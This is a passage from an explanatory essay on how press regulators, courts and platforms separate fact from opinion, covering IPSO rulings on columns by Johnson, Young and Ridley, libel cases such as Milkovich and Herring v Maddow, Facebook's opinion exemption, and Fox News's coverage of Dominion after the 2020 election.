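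The day before Ridley's column appeared, the Mail on Sunday published a news article on the same claims. Its headline said world leaders "were duped over global warming", according to InPublishing's *IPSO rules against Mail on Sunday on global warming article*. Ward complained about that too, and won. Press Gazette reported that IPSO objected to the paper calling Bates's testimony "irrefutable evidence" that the study relied on misleading, unverified data. IPSO thus let a columnist use Bates's claims to accuse scientists of fake news but did not let a news article present them as proof. Ward was still dissatisfied, saying in iMediaEthics' *World leaders were duped over global warming* that IPSO had again examined only whether the paper reported Bates accurately, not whether Bates was right.

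### Honest opinion in English libel law

Libel judges also have to separate fact from opinion, but they do it to decide whether someone whose reputation has suffered can win a claim against the writer. A sentence can therefore be safe from a libel claim and still mislead readers.

In English law, a writer can use the defence of honest opinion under section 3 of the *Defamation Act 2013*. She must show that her statement was one of opinion and that it indicated, at least in general terms, what the opinion was based on. She must also show that an honest person could have held the opinion on the basis of some fact that existed when she published it. (In some cases she can rely instead on a factual assertion in a legally privileged statement.) The defence then succeeds unless the other side proves that she did not hold the opinion.

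The Court of Appeal's decision in *Bridgen v Hancock* (2026) illustrates how much these conditions protect. In January 2023 Andrew Bridgen, then an MP, posted a link to an article about adverse reactions to Covid vaccines. He added that a cardiologist had told him this was "the biggest crime against humanity since the Holocaust". Matt Hancock, a former health secretary, wrote a post denouncing "anti-semitic, anti-vax, anti-scientific conspiracy theories" spread by a sitting MP, whom he did not name. Bridgen sued over the word "anti-semitic".

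A High Court judge found that everything in Hancock's post was opinion except the statement that an MP had said something about vaccination that morning. But she refused to decide the case without a trial, partly because she thought it might help to know whether other respected commentators had considered Bridgen's post antisemitic. Bridgen also had a letter from 26 Jewish doctors and scientists arguing that it was not.

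Hancock appealed and won. Warby, the judge in Coulter's case against IPSO, had since joined the Court of Appeal and gave the leading judgment. He ruled that other people's views were not admissible on this question, because the defence protects even cranks and people whose opinions nobody shares. Bridgen could not have defeated it by proving that nobody agreed with Hancock. The judges had to decide only whether an honest person could think the post was antisemitic, "however unreasonably or even irrationally", not whether it was. Warby thought that such a person could believe Bridgen had trivialised the Holocaust by comparing a vaccination programme with it.

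Bridgen had also relied on a published definition of antisemitism. Warby set it aside because antisemitism is an ordinary word with no generally agreed definition. IPSO had reasoned similarly about "fake news". A word that condemns people is easiest to defend when nobody can agree on what it means, but such words also tell readers the least about what the person did.

The columnist who wrote about buses would probably be safe using the word "extremists", then. Her guess about Councillor Hale's motives might be safe too. Warby discusses an earlier case, *Branson v Bower*, in which a journalist attacked the businessman Richard Branson's motives for bidding to run the National Lottery. The court treated those remarks as comment, and the journalist won because an honest person could have made them. But for the defence to work, the opinion must be based on a true fact. If the bus company had given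 Hale nothing, the columnist would need another true fact that could support her accusation.

### "In my opinion, Jones is a liar"

American judges ask whether a statement asserts or implies something that could be proved false. The leading case began with a newspaper column about Michael Milkovich, a high school wrestling coach in Ohio. According to Quimbee's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co*, the columnist, Theodore Diadiun, wrote that anyone who had attended a wrestling meet "knows in his heart" that Milkovich had lied at a hearing about it. The trial court dismissed the coach's libel suit because it found that Diadiun was expressing an opinion.

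In 1990, the US Supreme Court reversed that result by seven votes to two in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co*. It held that the constitution does not give opinion a "wholesale defamation exemption". The Court reasoned that someone who says "In my opinion, Jones is a liar" still implies facts about Jones. A reasonable person could read Diadiun's column as an assertion that Milkovich had committed perjury, and someone could investigate whether he had.

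Justice William Brennan dissented. Casebriefs' *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co* summarises his view that the column's language showed readers they were getting speculation and moral outrage. He also thought conjecture is vital to the free flow of ideas. He agreed with the majority that opinion can imply a fact, but thought readers would not have taken this column to imply one.

That disagreement matters more than the outcome. The majority left room for exaggeration and figurative language, which nobody takes literally, so not every harsh accusation counts as a statement of fact. Later courts have therefore had to look at a sentence's context to decide whether a reasonable reader or viewer would take it as one.

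### How context protects a factual-sounding sentence

In December 2018 the Fox News host Tucker Carlson discussed payments to two women who said they had had affairs with Donald Trump. One of them, the former model Karen McDougal, said the publisher of the National Enquirer had paid her $150,000 for the rights to her story. Carlson told viewers, "Remember the facts of the story. These are undisputed." He then said that the two women had approached Trump and threatened to ruin his career and humiliate his family unless he gave them money. He called this "a classic case of extortion".

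McDougal sued for slander and lost. In *McDougal v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2020), Judge Mary Kay Vyskocil of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York began with earlier cases in which courts had treated "extortion" and "blackmail" as hyperbole, particularly in political arguments. Carlson had been arguing about whether prosecutors were treating Trump unfairly, so she thought viewers would understand the accusation as part of that argument. She also decided that viewers should understand from the "general tenor" of the whole programme that Carlson was not stating actual facts about the topics he discussed. She agreed with Fox that, given Carlson's reputation, a reasonable viewer would start watching with some scepticism.

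She also relied on the fact that Carlson had agreed at the start to assume "for the sake of argument" that Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer, had told prosecutors the truth.

This last step is weak. In Carlson's summary, Cohen had said that he arranged payments to two women who claimed affairs, and "that's the entire story". Carlson added the threats himself, after telling viewers that the facts were undisputed. The judge accepted that courts more readily treat "extortion" as hyperbole when the speaker gives no details of the supposed crime. Carlson had given details, but she called them "overheated rhetoric" of the kind people expect from such programmes.

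McDougal would have lost anyway, because as a public figure she had to show reason to think Carlson knew his statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Her evidence included 47 tweets in which Trump had praised Carlson, but the judge found that these showed nothing about what Carlson knew. WHYY's *You Literally Can't Believe the Facts Tucker Carlson Tells You* took the ruling to mean what its headline suggests. That reading goes further than the decision, which concerned one segment, but it is understandable given the remark about the show's general tenor.

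In July 2019 Rachel Maddow, a host on the rival channel MSNBC, made an accusation that sounded equally factual. The Daily Beast had reported that a journalist at One America News, a pro-Trump channel, also worked for a news outlet funded by the Russian government. Maddow told viewers that the channel "really literally is paid Russian propaganda". She added that its politics reporter "is paid by the Russian government to produce propaganda for that government", according to TVNewsCheck. The channel's owner, Herring Networks, sued for $10 million.

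Herring Networks (2020) argued that Maddow meant the statement as fact and that viewers could reasonably take it as fact. It pointed out that a court could treat her words as protected opinion only if no reasonable person could take them as fact. Her use of "literally" doesn't help her case. But the company lost in the trial court, and three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously upheld the decision in *Herring Networks, Inc. v. Maddow* (2021). The Times of San Diego's *Rachel Maddow Wins in 9th Circuit* (2021) reports that they concluded "no reasonable viewer" could think she was implying an assertion of objective fact.

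The judges considered the six disputed words in the context of the segment. Maddow had laughed and shaken her head throughout, and her tone suggested that she was reacting to news rather than breaking it. More importantly, according to Courthouse News, she had disclosed all the relevant facts before and after the phrase. The trial judge had found that she presented the Daily Beast's article accurately, and Loeb & Loeb's *Herring Networks v. Rachel Maddow* (2020) notes that the article was on the screen as she spoke.

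Both hosts won their cases, but only Maddow's viewers could judge the exaggeration from what they heard on air. They heard that one reporter had a connection with the Russian government, so they could see how much she was exaggerating when she called the whole channel propaganda. Carlson's viewers could discount "extortion" only if they already knew that his account of what the women did was disputed, or if they habitually doubted what he said.

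The law professor Clay Calvert argues in *Privileging Opinion, Denigrating Discourse* that defamation law, as applied in both decisions, promotes exaggeration on television talk shows at the expense of more meaningful discussion. This danger seems greater with the reasoning in Carlson's case, where the host's reputation for exaggerating helped to protect him. A host known for care would lose some of that protection. The Popehat Report, which covers free speech law, makes the related criticism that the standard depends on a hypothetical reasonable person, so a court does not ask what the programme's actual audience believed.

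Context can also count against a writer. IPSO found that the order of sentences in Forsyth's column about trade with Canada and Australia made true statements misleading. It considered what impression readers would take away, because the accuracy rule exists to protect them. An editor who instead applied the test from McDougal's case could print a false account of what somebody did, as long as the columnist was well enough known for overstatement.

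### Facebook's exemption

During the first impeachment inquiry into Trump, in 2019, Senator Lindsey Graham told a television interviewer that the complaint that led to the inquiry was hearsay. The interviewer pointed out that a White House record of a phone call supported much of the complaint. After some argument, Graham replied that she had an opinion and he had an opinion. Poynter's *Sorting fact from opinion in the impeachment debate* gives this as an example of a politician avoiding a fact-check by calling his statement an opinion.

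Facebook was then about to let publishers avoid false ratings in the same way, by having their articles classed as opinion. Outside fact-checkers working with the company could rate articles as false. Five climate scientists had reviewed a Washington Examiner op-ed by the CO2 Coalition, which claimed that computer models of global warming had proved overblown. The op-ed received a "False" rating. After the group objected, Facebook removed the rating and classed the piece as opinion, according to Nexus Media News. Andrew Dessler, one of the scientists, said the op-ed had "100 percent deserved" its bad review.

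Soon afterwards the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook planned to exempt opinion and satire from fact-checking. According to the News Literacy Project's *Curriculum Connection*, Facebook would not send such posts to its fact-checkers, show them to fewer people or display fact-checks beside them. The exemption would cover even posts with demonstrably false claims. This went further than newspaper practice, which exempts columnists from neutrality but still checks their figures.

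Nieman Lab noted that people who made damaging fake news had long tried to protect it by calling it satire, and thought that Facebook was now making this easier. NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the media, quoted a New York Times reporter who warned that people acting in bad faith could disguise a lot of misinformation as opinion. Facebook, rather than the publisher, made the final decision about which posts qualified. But if the company had classed the bus column as opinion, the claim about the shops would have gone unrated, as would the demand to mend the roads.

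There was a reasonable case for the exemption. Conservative outlets had complained that fact-checkers were labelling their opinion articles false. Whether or not the checkers were biased, a "False" rating was a blunt response to an argument. When a newspaper's fact-checker finds a bad figure, the columnist can replace it before publication. Facebook's fact-checkers rated articles that were already out, and a bad rating reduced the audience for the whole article, including the parts that nobody could call false. It is hard to say how many of the six sentences about buses would have to be wrong before the column deserved a "False" rating.

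A mistaken rating could therefore suppress an opinion, and mistakes were likely. Angie Drobnic Holan, the editor of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, told the Journal that the line between fact and opinion is not always as clear as people might think. A company that decides how many people see an article has good reason to be careful with doubtful cases, but that doesn't justify protecting a plain factual error just because it appears in an op-ed. Facebook could have allowed its checkers to mark the sentence that was wrong. According to Fox News, it was also planning to let publishers appeal against ratings, which would have offered some protection without exempting anyone.

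In August 2020 Facebook said that calling something opinion "isn't meant to give a free pass to content that spreads false information". Poynter (2020) reported that Facebook's fact-checkers, many of whom had thought opinion was outside the programme, could now rate an opinion article if it was based on false information. Like the bus columnist's editor, they would have had to decide whether "killed" was a claim about the shops or just a strong way of expressing dislike for the lanes.

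## How well newspapers checked and corrected their opinion pages

A newspaper that promises accurate columns will still print some false ones. Its editors may catch an error before publication, or a regulator or court may step in afterwards. In nearly all the cases below, however, an outsider such as a rival journalist, a scientist or an annoyed reader found the error. The paper or the regulator then had to decide how to respond.

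### Two American columnists

On 17 March 2008, Bill Kristol repeated a false claim about Barack Obama in his New York Times column. The claim came from a writer at the conservative website Newsmax, who placed Obama in his pastor's church on 22 July the previous year. Just after seven in the morning, Marc Ambinder of the Atlantic pointed out that Obama had been in Miami on 22 July. About five hours later, Kristol put a note of regret at the top of his column online, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

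The Times handled the error less well than Kristol did. A spokeswoman at first told the magazine that he had written nothing technically inaccurate, because he was only citing another outlet's report. By that reasoning, a columnist could repeat any falsehood that someone else had already published.

Kristol had by then written eleven columns for the Times, and two of them contained clear errors. His first column attributed one conservative writer's words to another. Nearly one in five is a bad rate, but it covers only one writer's first ten weeks and counts only the errors that somebody noticed. The magazine saw no sign that the Times planned to start checking its columnists, and Kingsbury's extra fact-checkers arrived at least twelve years later.

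George Will's error in the Washington Post in February 2009 was easier to check but harder to get corrected. Arguing that people worried too much about global warming, Will wrote that global sea ice had returned to its 1979 level, and cited a research centre at the University of Illinois. The researchers contradicted him on their website. Zimmer (2009), in *George Will*, commented that "16.79 does not equal 15.45". The first figure was the ice level for 1979 and the second the level for 2009, a fall of about 8 percent. Zimmer thought two seconds of fact-checking would have caught the mistake. He was a science writer who had started out as a fact-checker, but he also repeated the name Will had given for the centre, and seven weeks later added a note saying that no centre of that name existed.

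The Post said it had checked the column. Its ombudsman, who looks into readers' complaints, was told that Will's personal assistants, two syndication editors and the paper's copy editors had all gone over it. *You Call That Fact-Checking?* (Zimmer, 2009) quotes the head of the Post's syndication service refusing to issue a correction. He said the paper had plenty of references that supported Will and "others that dispute that".

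That answer was inadequate because Will had told readers what one institution's data showed, and the institution had said he was wrong. It would have been reasonable if scientists had disagreed about a difficult question. Perhaps everyone who handled the column asked whether Will had a source without checking the claim with that source. Another editor would not have helped without contacting the institution.

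Syndication makes it less clear who is responsible for checking a column. *When it comes to the truth of opinion columns, it’s reader beware* (NationofChange, 2020) is by an occasional contributor to the Philadelphia Inquirer's opinion pages, who always got a call from an editor or fact-checker. The contributor suspected that nobody made such calls about Marc Thiessen, whose Washington Post column the Inquirer also ran. Neither paper answered questions about this.

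The article's main example doesn't prove much. Thiessen had written that a bipartisan board appointed the head of the US Postal Service, and the article objected that Donald Trump had picked all six of the board's members. But a president can pick people from both parties, so Thiessen had left out something his readers would have wanted to know rather than stated something false. It is still plausible that papers check outsiders harder than their own columnists, since the Times had openly done so for years.

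### The op-eds of June 2020

On 3 June 2020 the New York Times published an op-ed in which Senator Tom Cotton called for troops to put down rioting during that summer's Black Lives Matter protests. Two days later the paper added a statement that the essay "fell short of our standards and should not have been published". James Bennet, who ran the opinion section, left the paper, and his successor, Kathleen Kingsbury, introduced heavier checking.

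The Cotton case led to more changes than Kristol's or Will's. But it is an awkward example of the accuracy rule at work, because Cotton's critics mostly objected to his opinion. The NewsGuild of New York, the union for Times journalists, said his message put Black staff in danger and was likely to encourage violence. According to The Objective, the Times admitted in its statement only to failures of fact-checking and style.

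Both complaints could be fair. But if editors look for factual errors only after readers object to an opinion, unpopular writers will face a stricter test than popular ones. Editors can avoid this by checking every op-ed equally hard before it runs, including those unlikely to draw protest.

The following month, the Wall Street Journal's news staff wrote a letter criticising the paper's opinion pages, over which they had no power. The Objective links their frustration to an op-ed by Mike Pence, then vice president, headlined "There Isn't a Coronavirus 'Second Wave'". It appeared on 16 June, when the United States reported 24,885 new cases of Covid-19. Daily cases did not fall that low again in the next six months.

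Pence's headline was partly a prediction, and an editor in June could not have known how wrong it would prove, but she could have checked whether the figures available that week supported it. The news staff complained more generally that the opinion desk's lack of fact-checking made sources less willing to believe the paper's reporters.

### Columns before the regulator

Boris Johnson wrote a column for the Daily Telegraph between resigning as Britain's foreign secretary in 2018 and becoming prime minister in the summer of 2019. In his column of 7 January 2019, he argued for leaving the European Union without a deal and told readers that, of all the options pollsters had suggested, this was the one "by some margin preferred by the British public".

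Mitchell Stirling, a statistician from Reading who followed the polls, complained to IPSO the same day. The Telegraph first argued that the column was "clearly comically polemical", that nobody would take it seriously as a factual analysis, and that its author was entitled to make sweeping generalisations. A similar argument won Tucker Carlson's case in New York, where the judge thought viewers would expect exaggeration. IPSO rejected the Telegraph's argument, ruling in *00154-19 Stirling v The Daily Telegraph* (2019) that columnists may use hyperbole, melodrama and humour but must still take care over any claim of fact.

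The paper also pointed to five polls. In one, leaving without a deal beat both staying in the EU and Theresa May's deal, but came behind a trade deal like Canada's and "Don't know". The other four fit the column's claim only when the paper added together people who had given different answers. On 4 April, almost three months after the column appeared, IPSO decided that this evidence was not good enough.

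IPSO ordered the Telegraph to publish a correction in its usual corrections column and online. According to the Herald's *Boris Johnson's bogus Brexit claim prompts correction*, the correction stated that no poll had clearly shown a no-deal Brexit to be more popular than the other options. The Telegraph had run a news story about Johnson's column on its front page, but the false sentence was on page 18, and IPSO did not require anything on page 1.

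IPSO justified the light remedy partly by saying that the polls were "not material" to Johnson's argument. This is hard to accept, because Johnson was telling readers that the public already agreed with him, and the polls were his only evidence for that claim, even if a reader could favour leaving without a deal whatever they showed. IPSO reasoned in much the same way about Frederick Forsyth's trade column the next year. As a result, a paper faces a lighter remedy for a false fact if the columnist's argument could stand without it.

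In July 2020 the Telegraph ran a column by Toby Young claiming that people who had fought off colds caused by other coronaviruses would have "natural immunity" to Covid-19. He also wrote that London was probably approaching herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that a disease stops spreading. The latest survey at the time had found antibodies in only 17 percent of people there.

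A reader, James Whitehead, complained that the immune cells Young had in mind might make the illness milder but would not stop anyone catching it. IPSO agreed. It also found that surveys the Telegraph had offered as part of its evidence on herd immunity, listed in an article on Young's own website, Lockdown Sceptics, did not support what he had written. The ruling came out in January 2021, six months after the column. The day before, Britain had recorded 1,564 Covid deaths, its highest daily figure until then, according to the BBC's *Toby Young*.

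The Telegraph had not offered a correction, and IPSO ordered one. It said that people with these cells could still catch and pass on Covid, and that there was no evidence of herd immunity developing in London. Pack reproduces it in *Daily Telegraph forced to publish correction for Toby Young's claims*. The London Economic reported that the paper also took the column down. IPSO imposed no heavier sanction because scientists had been so uncertain when Young wrote.

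Young conceded that he might have been "over-emphatic" but thought IPSO was being selective. He said the World Health Organisation had at first put the death rate at 3.4 percent, and nobody had reprimanded the journalists who reported this alarming figure. That is partly because a reporter could attribute the estimate to the organisation, while Young was making his claim himself. His point about selection is stronger, because IPSO learns of most errors through complaints and so mostly rules on those that somebody disliked enough to report.

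Other columnists overstated their evidence in similar ways. In 2020 or early 2021, a Mail on Sunday columnist wrote that "a major experiment" had shown face masks to be useless. In the experiment, 1.8 percent of the people told to wear masks caught Covid, against 2.1 percent of those without. The risk was 14 percent lower in the mask group, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance, so the researchers called the result inconclusive. They had also tested only whether masks protect the wearer, while the government recommended masks mainly to protect other people. According to IPSO's *The Covid Report* (2021), the columnist was free to interpret the study, provided readers could tell that he was doing so and were not misled about what it found. Readers could not tell, and the paper had to print a correction.

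In March 2023 Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of the Conservative Party, wrote in the Telegraph that "sadly evidence shows" most children schooled at home since the lockdowns were not getting a good education. Tobitt reports in *IPSO raps Telegraph over columnist Iain Duncan Smith’s Covid homeschooling claim* that the paper could not produce any such evidence. IPSO published its decision that August (*17743-23 Yallop v The Daily Telegraph*, 2023).

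An editor would probably have caught every one of these errors by asking the writers for their polls, surveys and experiments and reading them. Only Young's might have required special expertise to catch. The New York Times now asks outside contributors for an annotated copy for this purpose. IPSO in effect asked for the annotations months after publication, when the only remedy left was a paragraph in the corrections column.

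Matt Ridley, who also wrote the column about "fake news" in climate science, published a Times column on 1 June 2015 that had a different weakness, because nobody outside the paper could examine its source. Ridley attacked international bodies that he described as sinking into "lethargy or corruption" and run by their heads as "personal fiefdoms". One of his targets was Spencer Oliver, who had spent 22 years as secretary general of the parliamentary assembly of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Ridley mentioned the limousines and tax-free status that went with the job.

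Oliver had no limousines and paid his full taxes in the United States. The Times replied that it had a duty to protect the confidential source of its information. *Times censured by IPSO over 'inaccurate' story* (Ponsford, 2016) reports that IPSO objected to the paper's reliance on this source without further steps to corroborate the story, though it did not dispute the duty. Oliver's long tenure and skill at fending off challengers did not justify an implication of corruption.

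IPSO also found that The Times had not offered Oliver a sufficient correction for the column's false account of his tax affairs. The paper printed the ruling on page 14 on 12 January 2016, more than seven months after the column.

### Repeating a disputed claim

A paper may also keep making a claim while others dispute it. On 5 February 2017, the Mail on Sunday published an article by David Rose about world leaders being "duped" over global warming. IPSO later found the article misleading. On 12 February, Rose defended it in a comment piece headlined "How can we trust global warming scientists if they keep twisting the truth?" He admitted one error, in the caption to a graph, and repeated much of the rest. The Mail on Sunday repeated the claims again in a news story on 19 February.

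Tobitt (2018), in *Mail on Sunday avoids second IPSO code breach*, says the original article was already under investigation at that point, but IPSO's *18693-17 Ward v The Mail on Sunday* (2018) puts the start of the investigation later. Even so, the newspaper knew that people disputed the story, because Bob Ward and others had already complained to it directly.

IPSO ruled against the original article, and on 17 September the paper printed a 650-word adjudication. The adjudication did not mention the follow-up articles, so Ward complained again six days later. IPSO declined to find another breach. It reasoned that the paper had been sincerely defending its coverage, that the faults lay mostly in how the paper had presented the claims rather than in simple errors, and that a regulator should restrict freedom of expression no more than necessary. It did require the paper to print the clarification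 it had offered, which appeared on page 2 in April 2018, 14 months after the comment piece.

IPSO could hardly expect a paper to drop a story every time somebody objects, since powerful people often object to accurate stories. But under this ruling, a paper can repeat a misleading claim after receiving detailed complaints, and only has to publish a note once the dispute is over. Columnists have even more reason than reporters to repeat a disputed claim, because answering critics is a normal part of their job.

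Rose's comment piece also made the new claim that green levies and taxes cost the average household more than £150 a year, while Ward put the cost at about £105. The paper divided £4.9 billion of official spending by 26.7 million households and got roughly £180. IPSO allowed the figure and said its role was not to reconcile matters of scientific debate, though the disagreement seems to have been about which costs to count.

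Ward claimed that five of Rose's articles had proved false within a year, and asked whether IPSO would now open a standards investigation. IPSO can't fine a publisher without one, and it had still never held one by May 2026, according to *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026) by the Press Recognition Panel, a public body that assesses press regulators. IPSO has therefore never issued a fine. It handles each false article as a separate case, so a paper that has to correct five faces much the same penalty for the fifth as for the first.

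### What courts can add

Unlike IPSO, courts can order people to produce documents and give evidence, and can award damages. But libel law protects reputations, and most of the errors above, such as those about sea ice and an opinion poll, did not damage anyone's. Of the columnists IPSO ruled against, only Ridley had made a serious accusation against a named person, so Oliver is the only complainant who might have had a libel case.

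In American law, public figures such as Karen McDougal can't win a defamation case by showing only that a writer was careless, although editors' checks are meant to catch carelessness. In England a writer can use the defence of honest opinion, which sets a very low standard for the opinion itself.

Courts are also slow. Matt Hancock posted his remark about Andrew Bridgen in January 2023, and the Court of Appeal did not settle until 2026 whether he could defend it as honest opinion. By comparison, Kristol corrected his column within hours, and IPSO took between three and seven months over the columns by Johnson, Duncan Smith, Young and Ridley. The threat of a libel suit may well make editors more careful before publication, particularly with accusations like the bus columnist's against Councillor Hale, but it gives them no reason to check claims that defame nobody, such as the sea-ice figures.

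### Errors that nobody reports

Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, counted the errors in a batch of articles from ten American dailies, including the Philadelphia Inquirer, the Miami Herald and the Wichita Eagle, and checked how many the papers corrected. Measuring how often the accuracy rule fails requires a count like this, because people remember famous failures for being unusual.

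Maier's team clipped 3,600 articles and sent a questionnaire to a main source for each one, asking whether the facts were right. About 69 percent replied. These sources reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, roughly half of those for which a source replied. The papers corrected 23 of the flawed stories, less than 2 percent, and the best of the ten papers corrected 4.2 percent. These figures come from Slate's account of the research, as quoted in the blog post *Why Newspapers Aren't Worth Buying* (2007).

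Sources can be wrong too, and some may have called a reporter's fair summary an error because they disliked it, so the figure of one half is uncertain. But the gap between 1,220 and 23 is so wide that even if sources were wrong about nine in ten of the errors they reported, papers would still have left most of the real ones uncorrected.

One explanation is that few people complain. In an earlier study of the News & Observer, a North Carolina paper, Maier found 262 sources who had noticed mistakes in stories about them. Only 1 percent, or about three people, had told the paper, according to WNYC Studios' *Newspaper Errors*. Some of the others did not know whom to contact.

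Asking for a correction may not have helped much. The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* reports that 130 sources in the ten-paper study asked for one and four, or 3 percent, got it. That is hardly better than the rate for flawed stories as a whole. A fair editor might have refused some of the 126 unsuccessful requests, but probably not all of them. At the Washington Post, the ombudsman who had asked about Will's column later found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests. Maier notes that a few dated from 2004 and that some readers compared the process to a black hole.

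The data are old, and web pages are much easier to correct than printed ones. The data are also not specific to opinion writing. Maier's method depends on a source who can recognise an error, and many columns have no such source. Johnson referred only to "pollsters", so nobody could have sent his source a questionnaire. If columnists interview fewer people than reporters do, fewer people will be able to notice their errors.

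### Reading IPSO's figures

IPSO received 6,534 complaints in 2025, and 78 percent of them cited accuracy, according to the news article *IPSO Annual Report* (2026). IPSO investigated 555 and upheld 53. Critics and defenders of IPSO draw opposite conclusions from these numbers.

In *Untrusted and unaccountable*, Sparkes and Chivers (2026) speak for Hacked Off, which campaigns for stricter press regulation. They point out that IPSO upheld only about 1 percent of complaints and dismissed 3,785 at the first stage without publishing its reasons. IPSO prefers to say that it resolved 68 percent of investigated complaints in the public's favour. It seems to reach that figure by excluding 191 people who complained about something another person was already pursuing. Of the remaining 364 complaints, IPSO upheld 53 and newspapers settled 193 with the complainant, a total of 246, or 68 percent.

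Neither percentage measures how accurate newspapers are. The 1 percent is low partly because one article can attract thousands of complaints that allege no breach of the code. Between March 2020 and April 2021, more than half of the 31,953 complaints IPSO received concerned coverage of a train derailment in Scotland. Every settlement counts as a success in the 68 percent, from a full correction to a reworded sentence.

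The most useful figure is probably the share of decided complaints that IPSO upheld, which neither side emphasises. Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025* (2026) reports that IPSO upheld 53 complaints and rejected 62, so complainants who got a decision won nearly half the time. That suggests papers often refuse to back down when they are wrong, though the strongest cases may have settled earlier and the 53 include breaches of privacy and other clauses. The number upheld has not changed much, with 52 in 2023 and 43 in 2024.

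A failed complaint does not show that the article was right. In 2020 a Spectator columnist wrote that "somewhere around 99.9 per cent" of people who caught Covid recovered. A reader complained, citing studies that put the death rate between 0.3 and 1.4 percent, three to fourteen times the 0.1 percent that the columnist's figure implied. The magazine cited other studies whose range included 0.1 percent. IPSO let the claim stand, partly because the columnist had written "somewhere around" and partly because readers would understand that this was a comment piece.

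None of these figures separates opinion from news, so they cannot show whether papers correct columns more or less often than news stories. They also leave out the Guardian, the Financial Times and the Independent, which do not belong to IPSO. A good comparison would take random samples of columns and news stories from the same papers, have the same people check every factual statement in both, and count the corrections. Individual cases don't answer the question either. The Times corrected its 2015 news story about Labour's tax plans in eight days, though InPublishing's *IPSO requires front-page reference to complaint* shows that it had to repeat the correction more prominently. The Mail on Sunday took seven months to correct its news story on climate data.

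In January 2025 the Telegraph reported on its front page that one in 12 people in London was an illegal migrant, a false figure it had wrongly derived from a study commissioned by the water company Thames Water. A comment piece in the paper relied on that story and repeated the figure, which also appeared on the Daily Mail's website. IPSO upheld complaints about all three articles. The columnist may have thought that a front-page story in the same paper needed no further checking, and many editors would have agreed.

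### What public argument caught

Supporters of lightly checked opinion pages can fairly reply that most of these errors became public. Columns are meant to provoke, and the people they provoke have a reason to check them. Ambinder found the problem with Kristol's column within a few hours. Stirling complained about Johnson's on the day it appeared, because he thought "a potential prime minister shouldn't be able to make things up". Readers might never have been so determined to check an equally inaccurate number in the ninth paragraph of a news story.

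This argument has some merit, and it is a reason not to conclude from a list of corrected columns that columns are worse than news. But it applies best to famous writers on subjects that already divide people. Few statisticians read the opinion page of a small regional paper. Hardly any of Maier's respondents told the paper it was wrong, even though they were reading about themselves.

Finding an error also didn't guarantee a correction. The researchers in Illinois publicly refuted Will with his own source's numbers, but the Post still refused to print a correction. Some editors prefer to print a reply, which continues the argument without requiring them to admit a mistake. A local paper in Lancashire published a reader's letter calling people who wanted a Covid vaccine "literally human guinea pigs". When a man complained, the paper offered to print a rebuttal letter from him, but he settled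 only when it agreed to publish a correction.

Sometimes an error has been publicly refuted before a column repeats it. From September 2023 the Conservative Party claimed that a Labour government would let in 100,000 more migrants a year. Full Fact published a check showing that the claim was misleading and asked the party to stop making it. The Migration Observatory, a research group, traced the number to a mathematical mistake. Richard Holden, then the party's chairman, later used it in an article for the Daily Express. 5RB's *Full Fact complaint upheld against Daily Express* records that the paper corrected the article after Full Fact complained to IPSO. Anyone at the Express who had searched for the figure before publication could have found the refutation online.

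## How partisan broadcasters treated facts

Broadcasters that present one viewpoint all evening are the closest thing in journalism to an assistant that an operator has told to take a side. Their viewers come for that viewpoint and sometimes want to hear false claims that support it. The best-documented case is Fox News after the US presidential election of November 2020, because a lawsuit forced the company to hand over its internal messages.

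### What Fox put on air

On 7 November 2020 Fox declared that Joe Biden had beaten Donald Trump. The next morning one of its hosts, Maria Bartiromo, interviewed Sidney Powell, whom she introduced as part of Trump's legal team. Powell said an algorithm had flipped votes from Trump to Biden. Bartiromo asked about the software of Dominion Voting Systems, a Denver company whose machines served 28 states, and told Powell, "I know that there were voting irregularities."

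Four days later Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer, appeared on Lou Dobbs's show on Fox Business. He said that Dominion belonged to another voting company, Smartmatic, which Venezuelans close to the dictator Hugo Chávez had founded to fix elections. Dobbs replied, "It's stunning."

Dominion's suit against Fox concerned twenty statements. Seventeen aired, and the other three appeared on the Twitter account of Dobbs's show. The accusations were that the company had rigged the election, used an algorithm to change votes, belonged to a firm founded to rig elections for Chávez, and paid kickbacks to officials. Judge Eric Davis of the Delaware Superior Court found in *US Dominion, Inc. v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2023) that none of these accusations was true. A hand count in Maricopa County, Arizona, had matched the machine count exactly, and Georgia's statewide hand recount had confirmed the result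 there. Dominion had also shown its source code to experts for both sides. Its own expert found no mechanism for switching votes, and no expert for Fox disputed this.

Fox conceded that the Venezuelan story was false. Its representative testified that the company would not say at trial whether Dominion had committed fraud. Fox argued instead that it had truthfully reported what the president and his lawyers were alleging. The New York Times had defended Bill Kristol similarly in 2008, when its spokeswoman said he was only citing another outlet. Davis rejected Fox's argument because someone who repeats a false accusation has still published it.

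### Fact-checks that changed little

In most of the newspaper cases, nobody seems to have compared the columnist's claim with its source before publication. Fox's research department, the Brainroom, did check the claims that Dominion had switched or deleted votes, and reported on 13 November that they were "100% false". Two executives testified that Fox should not air a claim once the Brainroom had found it false. Dominion also sent Fox reporters and producers more than 3,600 emails with links to evidence.

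Powell was back on Dobbs's show on 30 November, saying that all the machines were infected with code for sharing votes.

The checking had some effect on Jeanine Pirro's programme. Her producer told her she would have to include Dominion's denials, then forwarded the exchange to an executive and called her a "reckless maniac". On the broadcast that followed, Pirro showed the company's general denial on screen for fifteen seconds.

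Davis set out many private messages from people who did not believe the story. Tucker Carlson texted his fellow host Laura Ingraham on 19 November that Powell was lying and he had caught her. Ingraham called Powell "a complete nut". Another host, Dana Perino, wrote in December that she was losing sleep over lies on her network. Sean Hannity testified that he had not believed the allegations "for one second", though he had invited Powell onto his show.

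Ingraham's producer said he had talked her out of covering Dominion by pointing out that they would have to tell the truth, which would make Trump look foolish and make him angry at her and perhaps at Fox. As a result, her show did not give viewers a false story, but the producer's argument was also a reason not to tell them the story was false.

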